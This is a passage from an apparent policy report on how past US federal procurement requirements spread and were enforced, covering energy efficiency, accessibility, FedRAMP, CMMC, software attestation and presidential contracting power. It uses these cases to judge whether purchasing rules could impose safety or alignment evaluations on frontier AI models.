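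Equipment with sleep mode could still save little energy, because users could turn the feature off. Clinton's order required suppliers to ship machines with sleep mode switched on, but ENERGY STAR later estimated that it was active on about 95 percent of office monitors and only 25 percent of office desktop computers.

Harris and colleagues also quantified the spillover from a 2001 order by President George W. Bush directing agencies to buy devices that use little power when switched off. They estimated that after five years agencies would save about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and all US consumers nearly 4,000. They made this forecast only 18 months into the programme, so it is not evidence that the wider savings occurred.

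### Section 508 and accessible technology

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy, build and use information technology that people with disabilities can use. Tillipman says the standard spread to private customers partly because vendors documented their products' accessibility to win federal business, and other large buyers then began to ask for the same documents. This is plausible, but she offers no data on how accessible commercial products were before and after the standard took effect. Other disability laws also pushed companies to make their products accessible, so the effect of federal purchasing would be hard to isolate.

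Federal agencies' own compliance with Section 508 is poor. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* rates the average agency at 1.96 out of 5 for conformance. Only 37 percent of agencies' most-viewed public web pages fully met the standard. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment* puts the previous year's figure at 23 percent, but GSA warns against comparing the two because the questions and respondents changed.

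Agencies are much better at writing accessibility requirements than at checking that they are met. They averaged 3.44 out of 5 for including accessibility in their purchasing but 2.00 for testing and repair. Fewer than 30 percent of agencies almost always verify that what a vendor delivers is accessible, and agencies had tested only about 5 percent of their software in the past year.

Many of the failures are in web pages and documents that agencies produced themselves, so these results do not refute Tillipman's argument. The results suggest, however, that if vendors changed their products, they did so mainly because buyers asked for paperwork, not because federal buyers were likely to catch a false claim.

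Decentralisation within agencies does not seem to be the main cause. GSA found that conformance did not depend on an agency's size, and that agencies with decentralised components generally scored higher on implementation than those without. But the scores are self-reported, and an agency that tests more of its technology tends to find more failures. GSA is building a shared repository of vendors' accessibility reports, partly so that agencies don't repeat one another's tests.

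### Whether frontier models meet the same conditions

All four requirements gave suppliers a clear target: a LEED rating, a limit in watts, a published accessibility standard or a written plan with hiring goals. Frontier models have no agreed safety standard that a contracting officer could cite. The LEED study suggests how federal demand might help produce one. Outside firms have little reason to train specialists in testing models unless buyers want their reports, and buyers can't require reports that few people can write. A federal requirement for outside evaluation could give those firms their first steady customers, and private buyers could then hire them too.

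But the California cities chose a scheme that was already becoming dominant, while an agency buying AI would have to choose among immature tests. Simcoe and Toffel warn that purchasing rules can lock a market into the wrong standard, especially one that firms designed to prevent stricter regulation.

An alignment requirement would also be harder to verify. A buyer can measure a monitor's power use with an inexpensive meter, and an auditor can count a contractor's employees, but there is no comparably simple way to measure a model's dispositions. If most agencies do not consistently check accessibility, which has published criteria and testing tools, they are unlikely to check an alignment requirement without outside help. They could more easily confirm that a safeguard is present on delivery, but as with sleep mode, that would not show that it stays on.

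The one-product-line condition fits frontier models better. As with Section 508, a developer would probably meet most requirements in the product it sells to everyone, except those it could meet with a filter used only for the government.

Miller's results suggest that a developer might also keep its testing staff and methods after a federal contract ended. Employers apparently kept their new hiring practices because the practices benefited them. A developer would have a similar reason to continue tests that also prevent failures for paying customers, but less reason to continue tests for rare or distant harms. It would also have to rerun the tests on every new model.

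The federal government was the largest single buyer of computers in 1993, and governments at all levels accounted for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair. Federal agencies probably account for a much smaller share of frontier developers' sales. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their findings to markets where the government buys little, so their 30 percent figure is a poor guide to how far a federal AI requirement would spread.

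## Desktop, cloud and contractor security baselines, 2002 to 2026

After 1996, agencies again bought their own computers, and in 2002 Congress made each agency responsible for securing them. The government has since tried to set common security baselines, or minimum protections, for office computers, cloud services and defence contractors' networks. Agencies were to use the same list of desktop settings and share an outside assessor's evidence on cloud services. A single department wrote the rule for contractors and arranged for private firms to check compliance.

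### Each agency accepts its own risk

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) became law on December 17, 2002. It requires each agency head to protect the agency's information to a degree "commensurate with the risk". NIST writes the minimum standards and OMB oversees the agencies. The Act covers systems that contractors run for an agency as well as the agency's own. It also ended agencies' power to waive federal information processing standards.

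Agency staff first rate the harm that a breach of a system would cause as low, moderate or high. The rating determines which of NIST's controls (specific protections, such as encrypting stored data) apply. After someone tests the controls, a senior official reads the results and decides whether to sign an authorisation to operate. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf.

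That signature covers only one agency, so if twenty agencies want the same product, twenty officials must each decide. Separate decisions make sense because one agency may use the product for public maps and another for medical records, but most of the technical evidence is the same in every case.

### A standard Windows desktop

In the early 2000s the Air Force bought Microsoft software through 38 separate contracts, and its bases configured Windows differently. John Gilligan, its chief information officer, had learned from the NSA's penetration tests that most successful intrusions exploited missing patches or careless settings. In 2004 the Air Force merged the contracts into one agreement worth about $500 million over six years and used the size of the order to get Windows in one secure configuration. It expected to save about $100 million, and officials later reported that they could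 install urgent patches in days instead of weeks.

The leverage condition was easy to meet here. Windows already contained the settings, so Microsoft mainly had to test and support a particular combination of them, which cost little compared with the margin on half a million computers.

OMB extended the idea to the whole government on March 22, 2007. Its memorandum gave agencies until February 1, 2008 to put what became the Federal Desktop Core Configuration on their Windows XP and Vista machines. The configuration fixed several hundred settings and took administrator rights away from ordinary users to limit the damage from malicious software. In June 2007 OMB recommended contract language requiring software suppliers to certify that their products worked on machines set up this way. In February 2008 the FAR Council amended the FAR to instruct agencies to include common security configurations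 when they bought information technology.

GAO reviewed the results in March 2010 and found that none of the 24 major agencies had put every required setting on all covered computers. Several had adopted their own subsets of the settings. Many had not written the requirement into their contracts, and several had not fully deployed a NIST-validated scanning tool, which monitors compliance by automatically comparing a computer's settings with the official list.

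Agencies often departed from the list because an older application or website stopped working under the new settings. The Air Force controlled its own budget, its network and the Microsoft agreement, so it could make its bases fix such problems. OMB could set a deadline, but each agency paid for its own repairs. OMB's order also didn't pool the agencies' purchases, so they adopted the Air Force's settings without gaining the bargaining power it had.

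NIST and the agencies issued a successor baseline for Windows 7 in 2010. No study appears to have compared intrusions before and after the change, so the evidence that the configuration improved security comes from the reasoning behind the settings and from what agencies reported.

### One cloud assessment for many agencies

Cloud services made the duplication under FISMA more obvious, because a provider runs much the same system for every customer. On December 8, 2011, OMB created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA manages. Its motto was "do once, use many times". For most of its history, a provider went through these steps:

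1. The provider chose an impact level (low, moderate or high), put the matching controls in place and described them in a security plan. The moderate level has more than 300 controls.
2. An accredited outside assessor, whom the provider paid, tested the controls and reported the gaps.
3. An agency that wanted the service reviewed the evidence and signed an authorisation. Alternatively, a board from the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA could grant a provisional one.
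4. The FedRAMP office checked the package and listed the service in a public marketplace.
5. Other agencies reused the package to support their own authorisations.
6. The provider sent in regular vulnerability scans and went through a new assessment every year.

Reuse in the fifth step saved the most work, but the law limited it. FedRAMP gave officials shared evidence that they were free to distrust, and every agency still had to sign its own authorisation because FISMA made each agency head responsible for the risk.

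GAO reported in December 2019 that the 24 major agencies had increased their FedRAMP authorisations from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. But 15 of the 24 said they did not always use the programme, and one of them was running 90 cloud services outside it. Of the 47 providers that answered GAO's survey, 31 said agencies had used their services without a FedRAMP authorisation in fiscal 2017. OMB required agencies to use the programme but did not monitor whether they did. Providers also complained that agencies repeated reviews other agencies had already completed.

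Congress addressed the repeated work in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022. An agency must now check whether an authorisation already exists and, if so, presume that the assessment in the existing package is adequate for its own decision. It can still ask for more if it shows a need. Tillipman uses FedRAMP as an example of how federal assurance programmes become binding over time. It began as OMB guidance, soon became a practical condition for selling cloud services to agencies, and entered statute after eleven years.

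Authorisation was expensive for small providers. In a 2024 GAO review, agencies and providers gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions for a single authorisation. A provider also needed an agency willing to sponsor it. The sponsor did most of the government's share of the work, but every agency benefited from the completed package, so an agency had little reason to do the first review when it could wait for another to do it.

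### The 2025 redesign and its fast track for AI

In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Providers in its pilot no longer needed a sponsor. They replaced long written descriptions with evidence that software could collect and check, such as proof that every administrator logs in with a second factor. GSA also cleared much of the backlog under the old process. It said it had authorised more than 100 services in fiscal 2025, over twice the previous year's total, and that its final review took about five weeks, down from more than a year.

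In August 2025, GSA began prioritising security authorisation for conversational AI services that federal employees would use routinely, provided that the services offered business features such as single sign-on and kept agency data separate. This gave frontier developers a quicker way to sell directly to agencies, without going through a cloud company that already held an authorisation.

The fast track is a security review and contains no alignment requirement. An assessor examines who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how quickly the provider repairs flaws. A model could pass this review and still give dangerous instructions or mislead its users, so an evaluator such as CAISI would need to test for those risks. The track does show that GSA can offer speed as a reward. A developer that gains months of federal sales by qualifying early may accept conditions that it would resist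 if they were mandated without a reward, and GSA could add a model evaluation to the fast track.

### Defence contractors on their honour

Defence contractors keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, on their own networks. A 2010 executive order created a government-wide category for such material, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). In November 2013 the Department of Defense began adding a clause to its contracts that required companies to protect unclassified technical information and report intrusions within 72 hours. It broadened the clause in 2015 and gave contractors until December 31, 2017 to adopt a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171, which contains 110 security requirements.

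The department relied on companies to assess themselves. A company agreed to comply by signing the contract, and normally nobody checked. In July 2019 an audit of contractors' networks by the department's inspector general found that companies did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication or did not fix known vulnerabilities, and contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before they awarded contracts.

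Congress then required a consistent framework for contractor cybersecurity, and the department developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC mostly checks whether contractors meet existing requirements. Contracts already required companies that handled CUI to implement all 110 protections, so contractors that objected to the cost were in effect objecting to terms they had already accepted.

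### How CMMC shrank and slowed

The first version, from 2020, had five levels and required an outside assessment even at the lowest. An interim rule took effect in November of that year. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021) recommended better communication with companies and clearer performance goals for the programme. Small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the defence supply base, objected most strongly to paying for outside assessments. In November 2021 the department announced a narrower version. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out its three levels:

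| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company, or an accredited outside assessor if the CUI is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 more | A Department of Defense assessment centre, every three years |

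At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a company with some gaps can win work under Level 2 if it scores at least 80 percent and closes the gaps within 180 days.

The narrower version still took four years to reach contracts. The Department of Defense published the programme rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), on October 15, 2024. A separate acquisition rule followed in September 2025, and the first phase began with self-assessments on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments were to become the norm at Level 2 a year later. According to Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, the requirements cover about 338,000 companies and will apply to every relevant contract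 by November 10, 2028.

The rule is a single text, but many people have to apply it. The office running each purchase chooses the CMMC level, and the contracting officer writes it into the solicitation. The programme's managers wanted 70 percent of the relevant staff, or about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year of the start. GAO found that 267 had done so by September 2025. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log of the programme's progress by the compliance software company Secureframe, reports that parts of the department were enforcing CMMC at different speeds in March 2026, with some solicitations requiring an outside assessment and others a self-assessment.

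The supply of assessors was a more serious problem. The department expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside Level 2 assessment eventually. By March 2026 there were 103 authorised assessment firms and 1,074 certificates, about 1.4 percent of the expected total. To assess every company once in three years, each firm would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who said the programme needed thousands of assessment firms. The department had used private assessors to try to avoid the delays that computer manufacturers faced in the 1980s, when they depended on NSA's single evaluation centre. But assessment firms had to pass a government assessment themselves before they could begin, and they had little reason to hire staff while the start date kept moving.

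GAO had warned about this risk in March 2026. Officials told its auditors that they had not planned for a shortage of assessors because they did not control private capacity, and that they could issue waivers if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. Exceptions had weakened the C2 policy in the same way.

### The phase that did not begin

On July 13, 2026, the Department of Defense suspended the November 2026 phase before it began (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The department kept the self-assessments, some government-led assessments, and contractors' duty to protect its data. It argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* that industry executives had given the same warning about small suppliers.

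The department had spent more than six years bringing outside assessments into contracts when it suspended the phase and ordered their removal in one day. Byte Back (2026) explains that the suspension took two memoranda. One from the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, halted the phase, and one from the head of acquisition, Michael Duffey, instructed contracting officers. They had to remove outside assessments from open solicitations. For signed contracts, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, they had to remove the requirement before using the next option to extend the contract, or at the next routine modification.

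The decision relied on cost figures from the Small Business Administration, which put third-party certification at about $593,800 for a small company and self-assessment at $388,600, according to Secureframe. The total for small businesses was more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The department's own earlier estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 but covered only the assessment. The Small Business Administration's figures probably also include the work of meeting the requirements. If so, about two thirds of the expense remains after the suspension, because companies must still provide the same protections.

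DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the task force's members came from several parts of the department, the Small Business Administration and the White House, and that Davies promised to publish their findings. More than 1,100 responses arrived, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is weak evidence about the policy's merits, since companies that would have had to pay for assessments had the strongest reason to respond. Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who had led the programme's early development, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. By October 27, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI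 offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Suppliers also paid for inconsistent decisions about when the common standard applied, a cost that had little to do with assessors. Several industry groups told the task force that the department's offices marked CUI inconsistently. Where the marking was unclear, prime contractors imposed the full requirements on all their subcontractors, including some that would never see sensitive data.

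Some large contractors kept the requirement on their own. In April 2026 a missile division of L3Harris had asked suppliers to prove certification by July 30, and the department's memoranda did not require it to drop that condition. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its security questionnaire if they report a Level 2 assessment, whether self-assessed or third-party. Prime contractors have their own reasons to want secure suppliers, so they can keep imposing a requirement on them after the government loses interest in it. The same could happen with AI if integrators come to rely on a developer's test results.

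### The penalty for a false statement

With outside assessments suspended, the government relies more on the threat of punishing companies that misreport. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* makes this point about contractors' annual signed affirmations. Under the main law, the False Claims Act of 1863, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the recovery.

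The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government regularly pays despite knowing of violations, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. An agency that doesn't enforce its own clause therefore weakens any later case. This helps explain why the Department of Energy's letter on unbiased AI, as Tillipman notes, describes compliance as "material" to both award and payment.

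Contractor cybersecurity is well suited to such cases because it is scored numerically, on a department scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. In 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 and left it in place for almost a year after a consultant calculated minus 142. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 in a case involving two Navy contracts, according to Secureframe. Government assessors had scored it at minus 170.

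Whether such penalties deter false scores depends on the odds of detection. Suppose a small company could avoid the full $388,600 by filing a false score, and would pay a settlement of LOGZONE's size if caught. Honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeded about 77 percent. The comparison is crude because it leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the much larger sums a court can award. But few companies could expect detection to be that likely, and outside assessments would have increased the chance of being caught.

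An AI developer would face the strongest threat when it makes a precise statement, such as that it ran a named test on a named version and got a certain result, because an employee or an auditor could prove the statement false. A promise that a model is safe or well aligned would be much harder to challenge in court, because the developer can say that it sincerely believed the claim.

### Time, cost and effect compared

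| Baseline | From policy to enforceable term | Who checks | Cost to suppliers | Known effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Windows desktop | Under one year (2007 to 2008), but many agencies left it out of contracts | Each agency, with scanning software | Low: mainly testing that products run on the configured machines | More uniform settings and fewer administrator rights; no measured change in intrusions |
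| FedRAMP | About two and a half years (2011 to 2014) through agencies' own contracts; eleven years to a statute | An outside assessor, then the authorising agency and GSA | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars per service | Regular testing and scanning of hundreds of services; no measured change in breaches |
| Defence clause with self-assessment | Three years (2010 to 2013), with full compliance due by the end of 2017 | The contractor | About $388,600 for a small company | Inspector general found that companies fell short |
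| CMMC with outside assessment | Over six years (2019 to 2025); general use suspended in 2026 | An accredited private firm, or the department at Level 3 | About $593,800 for a small company | Too few certificates to judge |

The desktop configuration was adopted quickly because it required so little of suppliers. CMMC required much more, and from companies with much less to gain. At an illustrative profit margin of 10 percent, a small supplier would need about $3.9 million in defence sales to cover the cost of a self-assessment and $5.9 million to cover certification. With sales below the relevant threshold, the leverage condition fails and the company does better to leave the defence market. Even a few million dollars is minor for frontier developers, but the small integrators that build their models into federal products are more exposed. An expensive AI assessment at every tier could drive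 them out, as small defence suppliers warned CMMC would do to them.

The baselines have also diverged as offices revise them on separate schedules. NIST replaced the second revision of its contractor standard with a third in May 2024, but the department still requires the second under a class deviation. A FAR rule proposed in June 2026 would require contractors across the government to self-attest to the third revision, so a company with both military and civilian customers might have to satisfy two versions at once. Cloud providers face a similar mismatch. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned in its comments to the task force, *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), that a new FedRAMP category, Class C, may not satisfy defence clauses that still require the old moderate level.

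## The secure software attestation and the limits on presidential contract orders, 2018 to 2026

The closest precedent for an AI safety requirement covering all agencies is the secure software attestation, a signed statement about how a company develops its software. From 2024 to early 2026, agencies had to collect one from their software suppliers. The requirement applied to nearly all commercial software, but it never became a FAR clause. Over roughly the same period, appeals courts disagreed about how much a president may demand of contractors without a new law.

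### SolarWinds and the order of May 2021

By early 2020, Russian intelligence officers had broken into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. They inserted a hidden entry point into an Orion update while the company's computers were assembling it, so the update carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature. The company sent the update to an estimated 18,000 customers, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021). The attackers then went further into far fewer networks, including those of nine federal agencies.

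An agency that tested the update before installing it would probably have found nothing wrong. The weakness was in how SolarWinds protected its development systems, which customers could not see. President Joe Biden's response, Executive Order 14028 of May 12, 2021, therefore focused on how suppliers make software. Section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2021), set out a sequence of steps:

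1. NIST would publish guidance on secure development.
2. OMB would require agencies to follow the guidance when they bought software.
3. Within a year, the Department of Homeland Security would recommend contract language that made suppliers comply and attest to it.
4. The FAR Council would review the language and amend the FAR.
5. Agencies would remove products that did not comply from the Multiple Award Schedule and other shared contracts.

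The last step was the real penalty, because a supplier removed from the shared contracts would have lost an easy way to sell to many agencies at once. For most established software companies, that threat would probably have met the leverage condition. But agencies could not take the step because the FAR Council never issued the final rule it required.

### From NIST's framework to a form

NIST finished its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. The framework collects practices that well-run software companies already followed, such as restricting access to source code and looking for flaws before release. It describes results and leaves the choice of tools to the company, which suits companies of different sizes but makes it harder for a buyer to tell whether a given company complies.

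On September 14, 2022, OMB made the framework a condition of use through memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. An agency had to obtain a self-attestation from the supplier before using new software or a major new version of existing software. A supplier that could not attest to a practice could describe the gap, explain how it was limiting the risk and write a plan to close the gap. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could still use the software. Agencies could require an outside assessment of critical products and ask OMB for extensions or, in exceptional circumstances, waivers.

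The memorandum drew its authority from FISMA and related laws, which let OMB set security standards for agencies. Mondaq's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms* notes that OMB memoranda can bind suppliers only through a contract or other agreement. Without a FAR clause, each agency had to add the requirement to its own agreements.

The first deadlines were June 2023 for critical software, such as programs that control access to other systems, and September 2023 for everything else. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and unrelated to CAISI, had not finished the form in time. In June 2023 OMB issued a second memorandum, M-23-16, which gave agencies three months after the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for the rest. It also excused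 agencies from collecting separate forms for third-party components inside a product.

CISA and OMB released the form on March 11, 2024, and suppliers could upload it to a central repository a week later, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). The new deadlines therefore fell in June and September 2024, more than three years after Biden's order.

### What suppliers signed

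A company's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, signed four statements:

- The company builds its software in secure environments, with measures such as separate build systems, multifactor authentication and encrypted credentials.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or comparable processes.
- It records the origin of its own code and of outside components, as far as feasible.
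- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a policy for fixing them and accepts reports of flaws from outsiders.

The form's 2023 draft cited the federal law that makes false statements a crime, according to JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers*. An investigator could check parts of the first statement directly, such as whether developers had to log in with a second factor. A company would have much more room to defend itself where the form says "good-faith effort" or "as far as feasible."

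OMB tried to limit duplication by encouraging suppliers to cover as many products as possible in a single attestation that every agency could use. Agencies shared the text of the requirement and had a central place to find the answers, which addressed two of the three components of fragmentation described earlier. Each agency still had to follow up with its own suppliers and judge any plans they submitted in place of a full attestation.

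### Collection without verification

Neither CISA nor OMB appears to have published how many suppliers signed the attestation form. Even a count from the repository would have been incomplete, because suppliers could also submit the form by email or post an attestation on their own websites.

The most detailed public audit concerns a small agency, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures private pensions. *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (PBGC Office of Inspector General, 2025) found that the agency had listed its critical software and stored some attestations. But the list lacked required information, and in some cases staff had not adequately collected, reviewed or managed the forms. The agency was therefore using critical software that might not have met the minimum requirements. It agreed to fix the problems by July 31, 2026, and to ask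 OMB what to do about missing attestations (PBGC Office of Inspector General, full report, 2025). OMB cancelled the requirement six months before that date.

The auditors checked how the agency handled the forms, not whether suppliers had told the truth or their products had become safer. No study appears to have compared vulnerabilities in software from suppliers that signed and suppliers that did not. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies that already had good security could sign most easily.

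Suppliers also told the Department of Defense that it was unclear what made an attestation valid, what evidence they needed and how often they had to renew it. MeriTalk reported these concerns, which came from more than 400 responses to the department's questions about a plan to approve software faster. The definition of critical software also caused difficulty, and the Department of Homeland Security accepted a GAO recommendation to develop it further.

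The attestation probably took a well-run company only modest effort. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that members of SAFECode, the software industry group he directs, did not find it especially burdensome. Their main concern was that it covered only part of NIST's framework. He adds that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements. If so, the form changed little at those companies. It could have changed more at companies with poor security, but they could submit a plan instead of complying.

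### The checks that Biden ordered and Trump cancelled

On January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144 to strengthen the attestation system. According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), some suppliers promise to follow security practices but leave well-known flaws unfixed. A new FAR clause would have required suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, along with supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency customers.

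CISA would then have checked every form for completeness and a sample of them against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results by company and software version, and could have referred failures to the Attorney General. Sampling would have let one office serve the whole government without making every product wait for a full evaluation, which NSA's centre had required in the 1980s. A supplier that made a false statement would also have risked public exposure, even if none of its customers read the form.

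The order gave officials 30 days to recommend contract language and the FAR Council another 120 days to act on it, so the final deadline fell in mid-June 2025. On June 6, President Donald Trump deleted these provisions in Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). He kept the planned update of NIST's framework. Agencies still had to collect the form, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump's Cyber Mandate*, but the government would not check its accuracy centrally.

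That duty ended on January 23, 2026, when Vought rescinded both earlier memoranda in OMB memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called their process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Each agency must now set its own policy. It may keep using the form, and it may require suppliers to provide, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

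The process was indeed unproven, since nobody had measured its effect on security. But the administration had already cancelled the checks that could have shown whether the attestations were true. Lipner's account also casts doubt on whether the form was a heavy burden, at least for large suppliers, though small suppliers may have found it harder.

Agencies face different risks, but separate policies may leave suppliers giving the same information in many forms. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the rescission as a move away from a one-size-fits-all approach. No public list shows which agencies kept the form, so it is unclear how far requirements have diverged.

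### Two bans that reached contracts quickly

Congress acted much faster against named suppliers. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, fearing that the Russian government could exploit them. That December, Congress banned all federal use of Kaspersky products starting October 1, 2018. The FAR Council added the ban to new contracts in July 2018 through an interim rule, which takes effect before officials have considered public comments.

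Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018, covers equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. From August 2019, agencies could not buy systems that relied on this equipment. A year later, they could no longer contract with companies that used it themselves, even in work unrelated to the government. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into what they use, and they generally have one business day to report any listed equipment they find while performing a contract. Another law from 2018 lets officials exclude further suppliers without a new statute for each one.

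| Requirement | Authority | Time to a FAR clause | What the supplier had to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban | Statute, December 2017 | Seven months | That it supplied no Kaspersky products |
| Section 889 | Statute, August 2018 | One year for purchases, two for suppliers' own use | That it neither supplied nor used the listed equipment |
| Software attestation | Executive order, May 2021 | Never; first collection deadline after three years | That it followed secure development practices |

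Statutory deadlines helped the bans, but they are only part of the explanation. Congress had also called for a framework to protect defence contractors' networks, yet CMMC still took years to reach contracts.

It is easier to establish whether a product comes from a named company. An agency can search its computers for Kaspersky software and replace it with a competitor's product. Section 889 was harder to follow because some Hikvision cameras are sold under other brands and a large contractor might have them in offices around the world. The government expected compliance to cost industry billions of dollars, but an inspector can still open a camera and find out who made it.

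A development process gives a buyer much less to inspect. The evidence is inside the supplier's systems and changes with every release, and compliance is often a matter of degree. A company can also follow every listed practice and still suffer a breach. An agency could likewise ban a named AI model within days, but a ban does not make the remaining products safer. To require an evaluation of a permitted model, the agency would have to decide which tests to run, on which version, and what result was good enough.

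### How far a president can go without Congress

A president who wants to put a requirement into every contract usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. The Act's purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. The president may issue policies he "considers necessary" to carry out the Act, as long as they are consistent with it. The dispute is over how closely a policy must relate to economy and efficiency.

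The leading case in favour of broad presidential authority is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, from 1979. President Carter had ordered large contractors to follow wage and price limits that were voluntary for other companies, and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, sued. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and economical purchasing. It reasoned that the government might pay more at first if the lowest bidder refused to comply, but lower inflation could save it money over time. The majority warned that its reading did not give the president unlimited authority.

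Two years later, the Fourth Circuit found the connection too weak in a case involving Liberty Mutual, which sold workers' compensation insurance to federal contractors. The government had tried to apply its affirmative action rules to the insurer as a subcontractor. The court agreed that Liberty Mutual was a subcontractor but held that the insurance had no direct connection to federal purchasing, as Covington's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) explains.

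Biden's orders produced a sharper conflict. In September 2021 he required contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate. The Eleventh Circuit's August 2022 decision upheld an injunction in seven states, according to *Contracting by Executive Order*. The Fifth Circuit also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but withdrew its decision after Biden ended the policy.

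Courts also divided over Biden's minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024, following the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the Procurement Act. Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the Act is unconstitutional because it gives the president almost unlimited power to make policy, according to Wiley's *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* (2024). Later that year the Ninth Circuit struck the wage order down. It held that a president can use the Act only to carry out its operative provisions, which mostly cover the government's own purchasing procedures, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, which had blocked the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage order in February 2025.

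The Supreme Court has never decided the Act's scope. The revocation of Biden's orders ended the disputes before it could, leaving some doubt about how much weight the appeals rulings still carry. Trump has continued to use the Act, and in March 2026 he gave agencies 30 days to add a contract clause banning "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He reasoned that such activities create inefficiencies that contractors pass on to the government. Arnold & Porter expects this argument to face difficulty in circuits that read the Act narrowly.

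### The order on contractors' dealings with Congress

On November 20, 2026, Trump went further with an order covering every federal contractor and subcontractor. The order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), cites the Procurement Act as its authority. When Congress asks a company about its work or communications with the executive branch, the company must immediately tell the White House and the agency that hired it. It must also follow instructions to withhold material that the administration considers privileged. A company that refuses can lose its contract or be debarred from future federal contracts.

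The order's economic argument is that contractors may not know the executive branch's position and may therefore duplicate its work, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). The order's second argument is that agencies will share less with contractors they cannot trust to keep information confidential, which will make those contractors less efficient. The second argument is stronger, since contractors need information to do their jobs. But the order covers any congressional request about a contractor's federal work, including requests about overspending or poor performance, where disclosure could save the government money.

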